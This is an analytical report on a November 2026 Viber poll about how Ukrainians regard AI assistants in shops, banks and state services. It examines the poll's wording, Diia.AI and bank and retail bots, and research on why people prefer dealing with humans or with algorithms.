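# The November 2026 Viber poll on Ukrainians' attitudes to AI in everyday services

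## What Viber asked and what people answered

In November 2026, the messaging company Rakuten Viber polled Ukrainians about AI in everyday services, meaning the AI assistants and bots that serve customers or citizens in shops, banks and government. Of those who answered, 37% were neutral so long as the service worked well, 34% were rather negative and preferred to deal with people, 16% were positive, and 13% had too little experience with such AI to say.

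Viber is a messaging and calling app owned by the Japanese company Rakuten Group. It is the second most used messenger in Ukraine, after Telegram. The research company Gradus found that 59% of its respondents used Viber, 74% used Telegram and 54% used Facebook Messenger, according to InternetUA's *Українці назвали найпопулярніші соцмережі* (2026). In March 2026, the polling company Socis asked people which networks they used most often and let them name several. 28.7% named Viber and 58.2% named Telegram, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Only 7% of Ukrainians do not use social networks, majority use Telegram* (2026). Viber's share was probably lower in the Socis poll partly because of the question, since someone who opens Viber once a week for a family chat uses it but may well not list it among the networks they use most.

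The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал (24 Kanal) made the poll public on 30 November 2026 in *Опитування показало, як українці ставляться до ШІ-помічників у банках і магазинах*. Viber representatives gave the site the figures. The site did not report when the polling took place, so "November" refers only to the month of publication.

### The question about shops, banks and the state

Viber asked people how they felt about the introduction of AI into everyday services, and added some examples in brackets: AI assistants in grocery shops, state services, banks "and other bots". In translation, the four answers and their shares were:

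- Neutral, the main thing is that it works well: 37%
- Rather negative, I prefer communicating with people: 34%
- Positive: it saves time and simplifies processes: 16%
- I don't come across this much, I can't answer: 13%

24 Канал opens its article by writing that a third of Ukrainians regard AI in everyday services negatively. This shortens the second answer by leaving out the word "rather" and the reason, which was part of the answer people ticked and which the article gives only further down. Viber did not offer plain "negative" as an option.

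All three opinions came with a reason attached. A customer might dislike bank bots because one gave her the wrong information, and a man might not want a program handling his benefit claim, but neither may particularly want to talk to a clerk. They could still tick "rather negative", even though the reason given isn't theirs, or they could tick "neutral" because that answer at least mentions quality. So the 34% probably includes some people whose complaint isn't about human contact, and the 37% may include some who are fairly annoyed with the bots they have used. The published shares don't show how many.

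The scale is also slightly unbalanced. Only the negative answer is softened with "rather", which may have pushed mildly favourable people towards "neutral". Respondents had to give one answer for all services, so someone who is happy for a bot to find groceries but wants a person when a bank blocks a card had to combine those views.

Answers that were rather negative outnumber positive ones by slightly more than two to one. Neutral and positive answers together make up 53%, so a small majority raised no objection in principle. Without the 13% who could not say, the split is about 43% neutral, 39% rather negative and 18% positive.

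### What counts as a bot

A service bot is a program that answers customers or citizens in place of an employee, usually in a chat window or a messenger, sometimes on the phone. It may take an order, look up a delivery, explain a tariff or accept an application. Customers often have to go through the bot before they can reach an employee. *Чат-боти дратують українців* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian financial site Мінфін, reports that respondents were irritated by, among other things, a bot assistant's failure to connect them to a person and its extra offers when they had already chosen everything.

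Two kinds of program do this work. A scripted bot follows a tree of questions and replies that company staff wrote in advance. If a customer's new bank card has not arrived, the bot shows buttons for "cards", "loans" and "transfers". The customer presses "cards", then "delivery", and types in an order number, and the bot fetches the status from a database. If the customer instead writes "my card still isn't here and I'm leaving on Friday", a simple scripted bot may pick out the word "card" and show the card menu again. The bot is predictable within its script but can't do anything its writers didn't foresee.

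The other kind runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce likely continuations of whatever it receives. The company gives the model standing instructions (what the bot is for, what it must not promise) and usually some documents or access to customer records. The model uses these and the customer's message to compose a new reply each time. It can deal with the sentence about Friday, and might suggest collecting the card from a branch. But its reply can also be fluent and wrong, for instance if the bank doesn't let customers collect cards. Some services combine the two kinds, using a model to work out what the customer wants and a fixed script to carry it out.

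The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported that Viber added a folder of five AI assistants to its app, including a "cook" for menus and recipes and an "editor" for rewording messages, and that it sends users' requests to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for processing. People choose when to open these assistants, unlike a bot they encounter when they try to contact their bank.

The poll's question did not distinguish between scripted bots and language models. It was about AI, but its examples ended with "other bots", and few customers can tell, or have reason to care, what kind of program is answering them. Someone whose opinion came from years of using bots with button menus could reasonably have ticked "rather negative" and been counted as wary of AI.

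### What people use AI for

Viber's second question was about AI that people use for their own purposes. It asked what they primarily used AI for, and 24 Канал printed the following list:

| Main purpose | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 46% |
| Study | 8% |
| Work | 6% |
| Entertainment | 3% |
| Ideas and inspiration | 2% |
| Medical advice | 2% |
| Identifying an object from a photo | 1% |
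| Writing emails and long messages | 1% |
| Other | 4% |
| Do not use AI | 27% |

The question seems to have allowed only one answer. The shares add up to 100%, and 24 Канал mentions that people could choose several answers in a similar poll in September 2025. It prints the 2025 figures beside the new ones, but the two sets aren't comparable because the format changed. If people could choose only one answer, a small share doesn't show that a use is rare. The 2% for medical advice are people who gave it as their main purpose. Many others may occasionally ask a chatbot about a rash and think of that as searching for information.

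These percentages are shares of everyone who answered, including those who don't use AI. Among the 73% who do use it, about 63% use it mainly to search for information, 11% for study and 8% for work.

The article has a minor inconsistency in two figures. Its text says that 28% do not use AI and 7% use it mainly for work, while its list gives 27% and 6%. The Russian version, 24 Канал's *Опрос показал, как украинцы относятся к ИИ-помощникам в банках и магазинах* (2026), has the same mismatch, so translation did not cause it. The list is perhaps the safer choice because it adds up to exactly 100%, while the text's figures would bring the total to 102%. This is weak evidence, though, since ten rounded numbers can easily miss 100 by a point or two. Possibly the true values were close to 27.5% and 6.5%, and somebody rounded them down to make the list total 100%.

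If the same people answered both questions, at least some of those who would rather deal with a person at the bank use AI for their own purposes. Even if everyone who doesn't use AI was rather negative about it in services, they would account for only 27 of the 34 points. The other seven points, about a fifth of the rather negative group, would have to be people who use AI themselves. The real overlap is presumably a good deal larger, since some non-users must have ticked "neutral" or "can't answer".

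### Viber's stake in the answer

Viber has a commercial interest in the subject of this poll. It sells businesses tools for messaging customers in its app, where some service bots work. It has also spent several years building AI into its own product. Its parent company, Rakuten, agreed in August 2023 to explore commercial opportunities with OpenAI, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Rakuten signs MoU with OpenAI to develop services* (2023). Viber released its first chatbot built on ChatGPT technology that same year, in English and Japanese, according to *Viber AI Chatbots Offer Life Assistance to Users* (2023) on Rakuten's news page.

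In April 2024 Viber began to offer AI summaries of up to 100 unread messages in a group chat, and The Philippine Star's *Viber group chats now summarized by AI* (2024) lists Ukraine among the first six countries to receive them. In February 2026 Viber added a tool that corrects and translates a message before the user sends it, according to Delo.ua's *Rakuten Viber інтегрував функції ChatGPT*. In June 2026 it put ChatGPT into the app. Users can talk to ChatGPT in a separate chat, or type @ChatGPT in a private or group conversation to have it reply there. Everyone in the conversation can respond to it, according to Viber's announcement. The service is free up to a set number of requests. dev.ua's *Rakuten Viber integrated ChatGPT for Ukrainian users* quotes Viber's chief executive, Ofir Eyal, presenting it as useful "even for those who have never dealt with AI before".

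Viber would presumably like to hear that the public welcomes bots. Its representatives told a news site that only 16% do, which counts somewhat against any suspicion that the company doctored the numbers. The wording of the answers is more open to doubt. The positive answer lists two benefits of AI, saved time and simpler processes, while the negative answer mentions only a liking for dealing with people and no fault in AI. None of the options mentions mistakes, privacy or being stuck with a bot. The omission need not be deliberate, since short polls in messengers tend to have casual answers, but it kept the poll from recording the objections that would be most awkward for a company that sells bots.

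Viber often polls Ukrainians on many subjects. Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians continue to donate to Ukrainian defense forces, 4% serve* (2025) reported on a 2025 poll about donations to the army. 24 Канал's *Опитування українців показало, скільки дзвінків з невідомих номерів вони отримують* (2026) describes how Viber ran a poll on calls from unknown numbers. Viber put anonymous questions in its official Ukrainian channel, about 40,000 users took part, and the final sample was more than 36,000. The poll was opt-in, meaning that anyone who saw it could choose to answer. dev.ua's *A third of Ukrainians reduced news consumption in 2025* (2025) covers another poll that Viber ran in its official channel, at the end of 2025, with over 36,000 respondents.

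The November poll may have worked the same way, but Viber's polls vary too much in size to guess how many people answered this one. Another Viber survey on how Ukrainians use AI had over 6,000 respondents, according to dev.ua's *About 60% of Ukrainians use AI*. A poll on paid subscriptions had almost 2,000 (Калашник, 2026, *Сколько украинцев реально платят за подписки*), and one on buying phones had more than 20,000 (24 Канал, 2026, *Дослідження показало, як часто українці змінюють смартфони*). Oleksandr Haidamashko wrote the article on phones and, five weeks later, the one on AI in services. The later article doesn't state, in either language, how many people responded or how Viber found them. No release from Viber or report by another outlet has turned up with this information.

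## The case for AI in shops, banks and state services

The 16% of respondents who were positive chose the answer "it saves time and simplifies processes". The officials and companies that build these services argue much the same. By late 2026, Ukrainians could try an AI assistant in each of the places Viber named in its question.

### Asking the state for a certificate

Diia is the Ukrainian state's app and portal for public services. More than 24 million people use the app, according to razomua.media's *Every second adult Ukrainian in the app* (2026). The Ministry of Digital Transformation, which runs Diia, showed its AI assistant, Diia.AI, to President Zelenskyy on 1 September 2025, according to the President of Ukraine's website. The assistant worked only on the portal until the ministry added it to the app on 14 May 2026, a change it announced in *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026).

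The ministry calls Diia.AI an agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions about them. The income certificate was the first document it could issue. To get one, a person opens the chat on the portal and types "Get an income certificate". The program fills in their data and sends the certificate to their email and portal account, according to the ministry's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026). The applicant doesn't have to search a menu for the service or fill in a form.

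In the app, Diia.AI started with traffic fines and residence certificates for adults and children. When a driver gets a fine, the assistant posts a notice in the chat with a payment link. The assistant runs on Gemini, Google's language model. The ministry states that personal data stays inside Diia's own secured systems and doesn't enter the public version of Gemini. In May the ministry still described the agent as an open beta test. *Just say your request* (2026) explains that since July 2026 people have also been able to speak their requests on the portal and hear the answers.

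People sent the portal assistant 20,000 messages in over 6,000 dialogues on the first day, according to dev.ua's *Let's make Ukraine an AI-friendly state*. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used it and it had issued over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). That is about three certificates for every hundred users, so most people presumably asked a question or were only looking around.

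The app brought far more users. A million people tried the agent within about a week, according to razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026), and three million within a month, according to a ministry figure in EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). Three million is about one in eight of the app's users, which is a lot for a month-old feature. EconoTimes writes that these people used the agent to generate records and pay fines, but the numbers from the portal give reason to doubt that most of them did. Someone who opened the chat once and sent a greeting may well count as a user, and the ministry doesn't seem to have published a count of documents issued or fines paid through the app's agent.

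### Paying a bill at monobank

monobank is a bank without branches that works through a mobile app under the licence of Universal Bank. By its own count it has over 10.5 million customers, according to The Public's *What will happen to monobank*. On 14 January 2026 it added a feature that reads bills, as Литвин (2026) reported in *Monobank автоматизує розпізнавання рахунків у застосунку*.

To pay an invoice by bank transfer, a monobank customer can upload the PDF or a picture of it, or paste in a message that contains the payment details. The AI finds the firm's name, account number and registration code, along with the purpose of the payment, and fills them in. Customers would normally copy these out themselves, including the account number, which has 29 characters in Ukraine. "All you need to do is check if it identified everything correctly," wrote monobank's co-founder Oleh Horokhovskyi,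 quoted in Odessa Journal's *monobank has added invoice upload for IBAN payments*. Usage figures for the feature don't seem to be public.

PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, had started something similar for business clients a few weeks earlier. A client uploads a photo of an invoice, delivery note or contract, the AI fills in the payment, and the client checks the details and signs (ПриватБанк, 2025). The bank was also working on an AI chatbot for them. In October 2025, Andrii Hladush, who heads the bank's data work, promised that it would bring a different level of service (ПриватБанк, 2025).

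Neither payment reader holds a conversation, so customers might not think of them as "AI assistants". They may be the most useful AI many people use at their bank, but customers could easily have forgotten them when answering a question about assistants and bots.

### Filling a basket at Silpo

The supermarket chain Silpo launched its AI assistant, Mashrum Gennadievich (roughly "Mushroom, son of Gennady"), in about July 2026. According to dev.ua's *Silpo has launched an AI assistant with a personality*, the team first built an ordinary chatbot. It handled recipes and catalogue searches well, but the team found it "soulless" and held it back. They then gave it a character with moods and a sense of irony. Silpo's chief technology officer, Ihor Drozd, has since given a talk on how the team built it, *AI That Became Part of the Brand*.

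A shopper can ask the assistant for dinner ideas or a wine recommendation. The shopping-list function is the most likely to save time. The shopper photographs a handwritten list, the assistant finds matching products in the catalogue, and the shopper reviews them and adds them to the basket. Silpo describes the character as still "gaining experience", which is in effect a warning that it makes mistakes. The chain gave no usage figures at the launch.

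A rival chain, VARUS, began testing an assistant called Neomi in June 2025. It turned a recipe into a full basket, according to Terwin's *VARUS.UA simplifies shopping with AI* (2025). Shoppers can now fill a basket with a typed or spoken request, as dev.ua reported in *Ukrainian AI startup Neomi launched on VARUS.UA to automate grocery shopping*. The online marketplace Rozetka offers photo and voice search, automatic review summaries, and an assistant that helps people choose and compare products, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *AI-помічник Rozetka тепер підтримує запит голосом та пошук товарів за фото* (2026).

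### Assistants that people don't choose

People choose when to use all of these tools, and can still type out an account number or walk round the shop if they prefer. Other assistants answer whoever gets in touch. The State Employment Service has used a voice assistant to take incoming calls at its contact centre since about July 2026, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *AI почав приймати дзвінки на гарячій лінії служби зайнятості* (2026). At Epicentr, a large retail chain, an assistant handles about a third of calls to the contact centre, and the company planned to raise that to 70% by 2026, according to dev.ua's *Epicenter launched an AI assistant that already handles 30% of customer requests*.

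People who write to Diia's support service also get their first reply from an AI consultant, as UNN explained in *AI consultant processed 90% of requests in Diia without operator involvement*. The consultant is a different program from the Diia agent that issues certificates.

An assistant that fills in forms takes over a chore few people would miss, such as typing account numbers, but one that answers the phone replaces a person, or at least has to be dealt with before the caller reaches one. Respondents who were positive and those who were rather negative may have had different kinds of assistant in mind.

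### What the state hopes to gain

The state's most straightforward argument is that Diia.AI works around the clock. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Sets a Global First with AI-Driven Public Services* makes this argument and adds that citizens can ask in the chat instead of searching for information. A parent can order a child's residence certificate at eleven at night. For someone who works shifts or has fled to a country in another time zone, this could matter more than how clever the replies are.

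AI can also reduce waiting. The ministry writes that human operators in Diia's support service could not process requests in real time, whereas the AI consultant replies in about five seconds and resolves more than 90% of inquiries, across more than 165 services. The speed is a clear advantage, but the 90% figure needs more care because "resolved" seems to mean that no operator took part. razomua.media's *Diia's AI processed over 1 million requests* describes roughly the same figure in those terms. Such a count would include citizens who got a useless answer and gave up.

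Another argument for AI is that it limits officials' discretion, though the ministry doesn't put it quite that way. A clerk who decides whether an application is in order can also delay it, ask for one more document, or expect a favour. If software issues the certificate from a state register, nobody can do any of this.

Diia's ordinary button menus had already removed the clerk without a language model. In the ministry's announcement, Oleksandr Borniakov, then acting minister, described the new agent as a step on from "few clicks" services. The AI adds help with finding the right service. This saves a few seconds for someone who orders the same certificate every year, but it is much more useful to someone who doesn't know what the service is called or that it exists. Danylo Tsvok, a ministry official, gave the example of a parent who writes "I've had a baby". The agent would set out the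 paperwork and offer to apply for the state's package of baby supplies, according to RBC-Ukraine.

The ministry wants to take this further, so that people don't have to ask. Oksana Ferchuk, who headed it by August 2026, said that Diia would use data in state registers, such as whether someone is a student or belongs to a group with special benefits, to suggest programmes and payments they are entitled to. InternetUA reported that the ministry planned the first such service for the end of 2026. This is probably the best version of the state's argument, because people miss out on benefits they have never heard of, and a clerk can only help those who come to the counter. But it depends on accurate registers. Someone whose record is wrong or missing might get no suggestion, and would have no reason to suspect that one was due.

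The war makes this case more pressing. Mobilisation and emigration have taken workers out of offices as well as factories, while millions of displaced Ukrainians need new papers, often when they are far from the office that held the old ones. Roman Kyslyi, Ukraine's chief AI officer, told Euronews that wartime pressure to maintain public services was speeding up the adoption of AI, EconoTimes reported. In a July 2026 column for 24 Канал, Valeriia Koval, who works on Diia, suggested asking the assistant, among other things, how to get a displaced person's certificate. The assistant replies with a list of the required documents.

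Officials also use AI for their own paperwork. The ministry's *One correct prompt instead of hours of routine work* (2026) describes staff using it to proofread 50-page reports and write formulaic memos. In an office that has lost a third of its staff, this may help the public more than a chatbot would.

A program can keep answering during an air raid alert, when call centre staff go to a shelter. But both the program and the citizen's phone need electricity and a connection, which Russian attacks have often cut. The ministry's case is also weaker for people who stay offline altogether, though speech helps some people who would otherwise struggle. Koval mentions older people and those with poor sight, and compares speaking to the app with talking to a consultant at an administrative service centre, where Ukrainians deal with paperwork. The comparison is slightly awkward because those centres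 still have consultants.

### What companies hope to gain

Companies talk more openly about money. Uklon, a Ukrainian ride-hailing company, says that automated support "significantly reduces operational costs", and Vodafone Ukraine sees a clear return on its investment in AI, particularly in customer service, according to dengi.ua's *Investing in the Future*. Vodafone puts the total effect of AI at tens of millions of hryvnias. Ten million hryvnias is a few hundred thousand dollars, so the saving is useful to a national phone company but too small to change its business model.

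Banks put more weight on speed. Raiffeisen Bank (2026) reports that it has moved up to 20% of its operational workload to robots and AI, which carry out about 1.2 million operations a month. In busy periods, up to 93% of payments go through without staff handling them. "Digital employees don't take vacations. But they still need a manager," said Olena Lukianchuk, the bank's head of operational service. Customers never speak to these programs and at most notice that a payment arrived quickly.

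OTP Bank also uses AI in lending, to analyse applicants' certificates and statements so that it can make decisions and pay out loans sooner. Ihor Klots, who works on the bank's online lending, described this at a bankers' round table in July 2026, Izvestia Ukraine reported. The bankers there also said that AI agents were already selling loans and partly replacing operators. But they thought it was too early to hand over decisions completely, because the programs make mistakes and invent facts, and they wanted a person to keep final control.

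The ministry cites a survey of more than 200 Ukrainian companies by the firm Top Lead to show how widely businesses have taken up AI. According to *How AI is changing Ukrainian business* (2026), 93% used AI and 62% reported a positive effect on productivity and financial results. If both figures are shares of all the companies surveyed, about a third of those using AI reported no such gain. The companies' main reason for adopting AI was to automate routine work.

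The ministry acknowledges that the 93% doesn't represent Ukrainian business as a whole. Some industries supplied many more respondents than others, and Top Lead didn't weight the results by company size or by each industry's size in the economy. In November 2025 the ministry had also published an open invitation for companies to describe their experience with AI, presumably for this survey, and companies with no such experience would have had little reason to reply.

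The survey is also a poor guide to how customers encounter AI. The companies used AI most for analysing data and markets and for forecasting, then for marketing and sales, where about 64% used it. A furniture maker that forecasts demand with AI but has staff answer the phone would count towards the 93%.

### Visa's shoppers

The most favourable consumer figures come from a survey by the payments company Visa (2026). In it, 77% of Ukrainians had used AI as a shopping assistant, and nine in ten agreed that new technologies make online shopping much faster and easier. People used AI to find gift ideas (54%), compare prices (47%) and check reviews (43%).

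Visa and Viber asked about different things, which may explain why Visa's results differ so much from Viber's 16%. Visa's nine in ten were judging "new technologies, including AI-powered tools". That phrase could cover saved cards, one-tap payment and parcel tracking, and someone who likes those could agree without caring about AI. The 77% had used AI at least once for shopping, but many of them may have asked ChatGPT about headphones without ever using a shop's own bot.

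The Ukrainian sample was probably small, too. Wakefield Research surveyed 5,800 adults in 17 countries for Visa in January and February 2026, but Visa doesn't state how many were Ukrainian or how Wakefield found them. An even split would mean about 340 Ukrainians, and even a random sample of that size could be off by around five points. The survey may also have reached people who are more comfortable online than most. It found that 77% had used AI for shopping, which is higher than the 73% of Viber's respondents who use AI for any purpose, although Visa's figure can include people who no longer use it.

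Visa has a stake in the answer. It used the announcement to promote Visa Intelligent Commerce, its system for purchases that involve AI. Three weeks later, it presented an AI assistant that American banks can build into their apps (Banker.ua, *Visa запускає ШІ-помічника для банківських застосунків*, 2026). Its competitor Mastercard has completed Ukraine's first payment by an AI agent, together with PrivatBank.

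In Visa's study, only 10% of Ukrainians would trust an AI agent to make a payment for them. They seem happy to get help with searching and comparing, but much less willing to let a program spend their money.

### Who saves the time

A sceptic can accept most of this and still object that the savings go to the service provider, while the customer takes on work that an employee used to do. In each of the examples from banks and shops, the customer has to check the result. If monobank's AI misreads one digit of an account number and the customer taps "confirm", the mistake is at least partly hers. Someone with an unusual problem may also have to explain it to a bot and then again to an employee. In an October 2026 headline, Мінфін asked why banks invest millions in AI while "you" still spend hours on hold.

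The objection is fairly weak for form-filling. Checking 29 characters is less work than typing them, and nobody at monobank was going to type them for her. A teller at a branch could have, but monobank has no branches, and its customers gave up that help when they joined. The objection is stronger for telephone service, where until recently the alternative to the bot was an employee who looked things up for the customer.

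Service providers reply that AI handles the simple questions and leaves their staff more time for the difficult ones. The ministry says this about Diia's support service, according to razomua.media. In an interview with Banker.ua (2026), Serhii Sinchenko of the online lender Moneyveo says that AI takes over support staff's routine work without replacing them. He also says that customers benefit from better quality control. Before the lender changed its system, its quality controllers could check only 5% of conversations, so most bad service went unnoticed. The interview was part of a series on winners of Banker.ua's own awards, where Moneyveo had won for AI in customer service, so the interviewer was unlikely to challenge him much.

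This reply is hard to reconcile with the argument about cost. If a company's support bill falls "significantly", as Uklon's did, the company has probably cut some of the time its operators were freed from, through smaller teams or unfilled posts. That time is then not available for harder cases. Comparing how long customers waited to reach a person before and after the bot was introduced would show how the company used the saved time, but the companies' published figures mostly cover how much the program handles.

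They have a better answer in wartime than the one they usually offer. Where a company or an office can't find staff at any reasonable wage, the alternative to a bot is an unanswered phone rather than a helpful employee, so customers may come out ahead even if the company saves money too. How often this is the case will vary a good deal between, say, a regional employment office and a profitable bank in Kyiv.

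Operators cannot count on the savings either. In November 2026 Мінфін published a warning that automation can make service more expensive, and that businesses often start out wrongly assuming that simply connecting a neural network will cut costs at once.

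## The case for dealing with a person

The 34% who were rather negative said they preferred communicating with people. Even someone who hates small talk could share that preference for practical reasons. A clerk can depart from the script when it doesn't fit the problem, and has to answer for the result. He may notice that a customer is frightened or that somebody is cheating her. The customer can also argue with him, which is little use with a program that has no power to give way.

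### A wrongly blocked card

Imagine a woman who leaves her home near Sumy for Lviv and loses her phone on the way. When she buys a new one the next morning, her bank's fraud filter blocks her card because the purchase is large and far from home. The filter worked as the bank intended, but it was wrong in this case.

She opens the bank's chat on the new phone and presses "unblock card" in a scripted bot's menu. The bot sends a code to the number on file, which belongs to the SIM card she lost. When she doesn't enter the code, it offers to send another. A bot with a language model would understand her story much better and could explain why the filter reacted. But anybody can type a story, so a careful bank won't let a bot lift a block based on a story alone. Unless the bank has given it another way to check who she is, or an employee to pass her to, the bot can only tell her that she needs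 the code.

At a branch, a clerk can compare her passport photo with her face. He can also ask what she bought last week and check her answer against the account. If he is satisfied, he rings the fraud department to have the block lifted and changes the phone number on file. The bank asks for a code to confirm who she is, and the clerk has confirmed that another way. His manner hardly matters, since a rude clerk with the same authority would also have solved her problem.

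Engineers can build some identity checks into a bot. A banking app can compare a selfie with a stored photo, and Ukrainians can share documents with a bank through Diia. But signing in to Diia on a new phone usually goes through a bank, which is a problem for a customer whose bank has locked her out. Somebody will presumably fix this once enough customers run into it. A clerk is most useful in cases that nobody foresaw, which are rare but can matter most to the customer.

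Suppose the bank had a good reason to block the card. A man claiming to be from the bank's security department has told her to move her savings to a "safe account", and she wants the block lifted so she can do it. In the chat, her request looks much the same as before. A clerk might see her checking her phone every few seconds and ask who is calling. A bot could ask everyone that, but customers soon learn to click through a prompt that always appears.

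The clerk's openness to persuasion is also a weakness, because a fraudster with a forged passport and a sad story may convince him. This part of the case therefore depends on clerks telling honest customers from dishonest ones reasonably often.

Dealing with a person makes only a modest difference to responsibility, since a company can be liable for a wrong answer whether a person or a program gave it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A clerk, however, has to give a reason on the spot and may get into trouble if it is a bad one.

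Many employees don't have this freedom. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes customer service at Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. A rule-based chatbot sorted the enquiries, and those it couldn't resolve went to remote gig workers. These workers also had a script, in the form of decision trees that set out what to reply and do in common situations. The case for dealing with a person depends on that person having some authority, and call centre staff may have little more of it than a bot does.

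### Why someone might tick "rather negative"

Respondents to Viber's poll could have said they prefer dealing with a person for at least three reasons. Some may think that AI does the job worse. They should change their minds if the bots improve, so their view is close to that of the 37% who only ask that the service works. Others may value human contact in itself, like a widower whose longest conversation of the day is with a cashier, and even a perfect bot would be no improvement for them.

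Other people would happily check a balance with a bot but fear that the bank will then close the counter. Viber asked about the "introduction" of AI into services, and that wording may have brought out this fear. These respondents might be content with a bot if they could always reach a person instead.

Other surveys give only indirect evidence of people's reasons. Gradus' *85% of Ukrainians use AI, but only 6% pay for it* (2026) reports that Ukrainians prefer people in sensitive matters. Root-Nation's *Rakuten Viber Asks How Often Ukrainians Use AI Services* reports that some respondents to an earlier Viber poll hesitated to use AI because they worried about security or found the results of limited use. To separate the reasons properly, researchers have to keep the service the same and vary only what people know about it or whether they can get out of it.

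### Experiments on bots and people

The best-known experiments predate today's language models. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants chose whether to tie their bonus to their own forecasts or to those of a statistical model. Most of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model. In the first experiment, only about a quarter of those who had seen its mistakes did so, even though its forecasts were better than people's. Participants seem to have forgiven their own errors more easily than the model's.

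Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, then could revise the guess after receiving advice. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Those told it came from an algorithm moved their guesses about 45% of the way towards it, compared with about 30% for those told it came from people.

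The two results are fairly compatible, since Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst and colleagues' had just watched it happen. Ukrainians who have struggled for years with the menus in a bank's chat are more like the second group.

Dietvorst and colleagues found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Forecasting is very different from customer service, but the result suggests that some resistance to AI comes from having no say. Letting customers switch from the bot to a person might ease it.

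In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls from a Chinese financial company to more than 6,200 customers, who were randomly assigned to human staff or a voice bot. When the company didn't mention that the caller was a bot, the bot sold as much as proficient staff and about four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the bot disclosed this at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%. The bot's actual performance can't explain the drop, because the company used the same bot in both cases.

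Customers may prefer a person because they expect a bot to perform worse. Those who knew they were talking to a bot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, and many cut the call short. But the bot was selling loans, and a customer loses nothing by hanging up on a sales call, whereas someone with a blocked card has a strong reason to stay on the line.

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) provides better evidence that people value human contact in itself. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated supportive replies as more empathetic if they believed a person had sent them. A language model had written all the replies, so quality could not account for the difference. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which few people look for when they pay a traffic fine.

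Jabarian and Henkel (2025) found the opposite preference among applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Their study, *Voice AI in Firms*, covered about 70,000 applicants. Some were interviewed by a human recruiter, some by an AI voice agent, and some could choose. Of those who could choose, 78% picked the AI. Human recruiters still decided whom to hire, so the choice affected only who conducted the interview. People applying for call-centre work are also probably more at ease with such technology than Ukrainian pensioners.

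The experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) is relevant to what companies should disclose. Participants exchanged two to six turns with the same chatbot, which argued for a set position, and only the disclosure varied. Some saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it, while others learned that the bot was trying to persuade them. Disclosing this intent reduced persuasion. The experiment wasn't about customer service, but a shop's AI assistant that recommends a wine may also be there to sell one, and customers wouldn't learn that from a label that only mentions AI.

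The experiments support each of the first two reasons in some settings. They offer less evidence for the third, the fear of losing the human option. A bank could test this cheaply by giving half its customers a visible "speak to a person" button and asking all of them what they think of the bot. If people liked the bot better with the button, even when they never pressed it, some of the 34% would be asking for a guarantee that they can reach a person rather than for fewer bots.

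### Who depends on a counter or a phone

The strongest version of this fear concerns people who can't simply switch to a screen. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) studied them for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in *Думки і погляди населення України щодо електронних державних послуг* (2026). Its interviewers called randomly generated mobile numbers in September and October 2025 and spoke to 2,015 adults in government-controlled Ukraine. Over the previous year, 59% had used at least one electronic state service and 38% had used none, compared with 55% and 42% in 2024.

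| Age | Use the internet daily | Don't use the internet | Used a state e-service | Lack the skills (share of those who used no e-service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 96% | 1% | 75% | 1% |
| 30–39 | 89% | 1% | 64% | 6% |
| 40–49 | 88% | 1% | 67% | 16% |
| 50–59 | 82% | 6% | 55% | 20% |
| 60–69 | 75% | 7% | 52% | 38% |
| 70+ | 47% | 34% | 37% | 40% |

"Daily" here means at least three hours a day. A grandmother who reads messages for twenty minutes every morning would probably fall into the next category, two to three hours a week, so the 47% figure understates how many people over 70 go online every day. The 34% figure for those who don't use the internet at all is more reliable, and these people can't use a bot in an app unless a relative helps.

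Of the people who used no e-service, 77% said they hadn't needed one, 22% said they lacked the skills, 15.5% didn't trust electronic services, 15% had no device with internet access and 11% hadn't known the service was available online. Respondents could give more than one reason. Those who lacked the skills make up about 8% of all adults and roughly a quarter of everyone over 70.

Some people who answer "no need" may find e-services difficult, since struggling with a website gives them a reason to decide that they can do without it. Distrust, by contrast, varied only between about 12% and 20% across the age groups and was nearly as common among non-users under 30 as among those over 70. Young people who avoid e-services out of distrust are able to use a bot but don't want to.

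The share of people over 70 who used an e-service rose from 22% to 37% in one year, and across all ages, lack of skills was cited half as often as a reason for not using one. Still, 48% of those who lacked the skills did not want to learn them. Training won't reach these people, so they will need a counter or a telephone for as long as they need the service.

Poverty has a similar effect to age. Only 69% of people on low incomes were online daily, compared with 94% of those on high incomes. Anton Hrushetsky, the head of KIIS, pointed out that the gap had widened because internet use rose among people on middle and high incomes but stayed the same among the poor (UNDP, 2026).

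The same survey offers less support for the idea that Ukrainians in general would rather see a clerk. Of those who had used e-services, 85% rated the experience as positive. Half found going online the most convenient way to get a service, 12% preferred to visit an administrative service centre, and 32% thought both equally good. Users over 70 were the only age group to favour the centre, by 36% to 28%.

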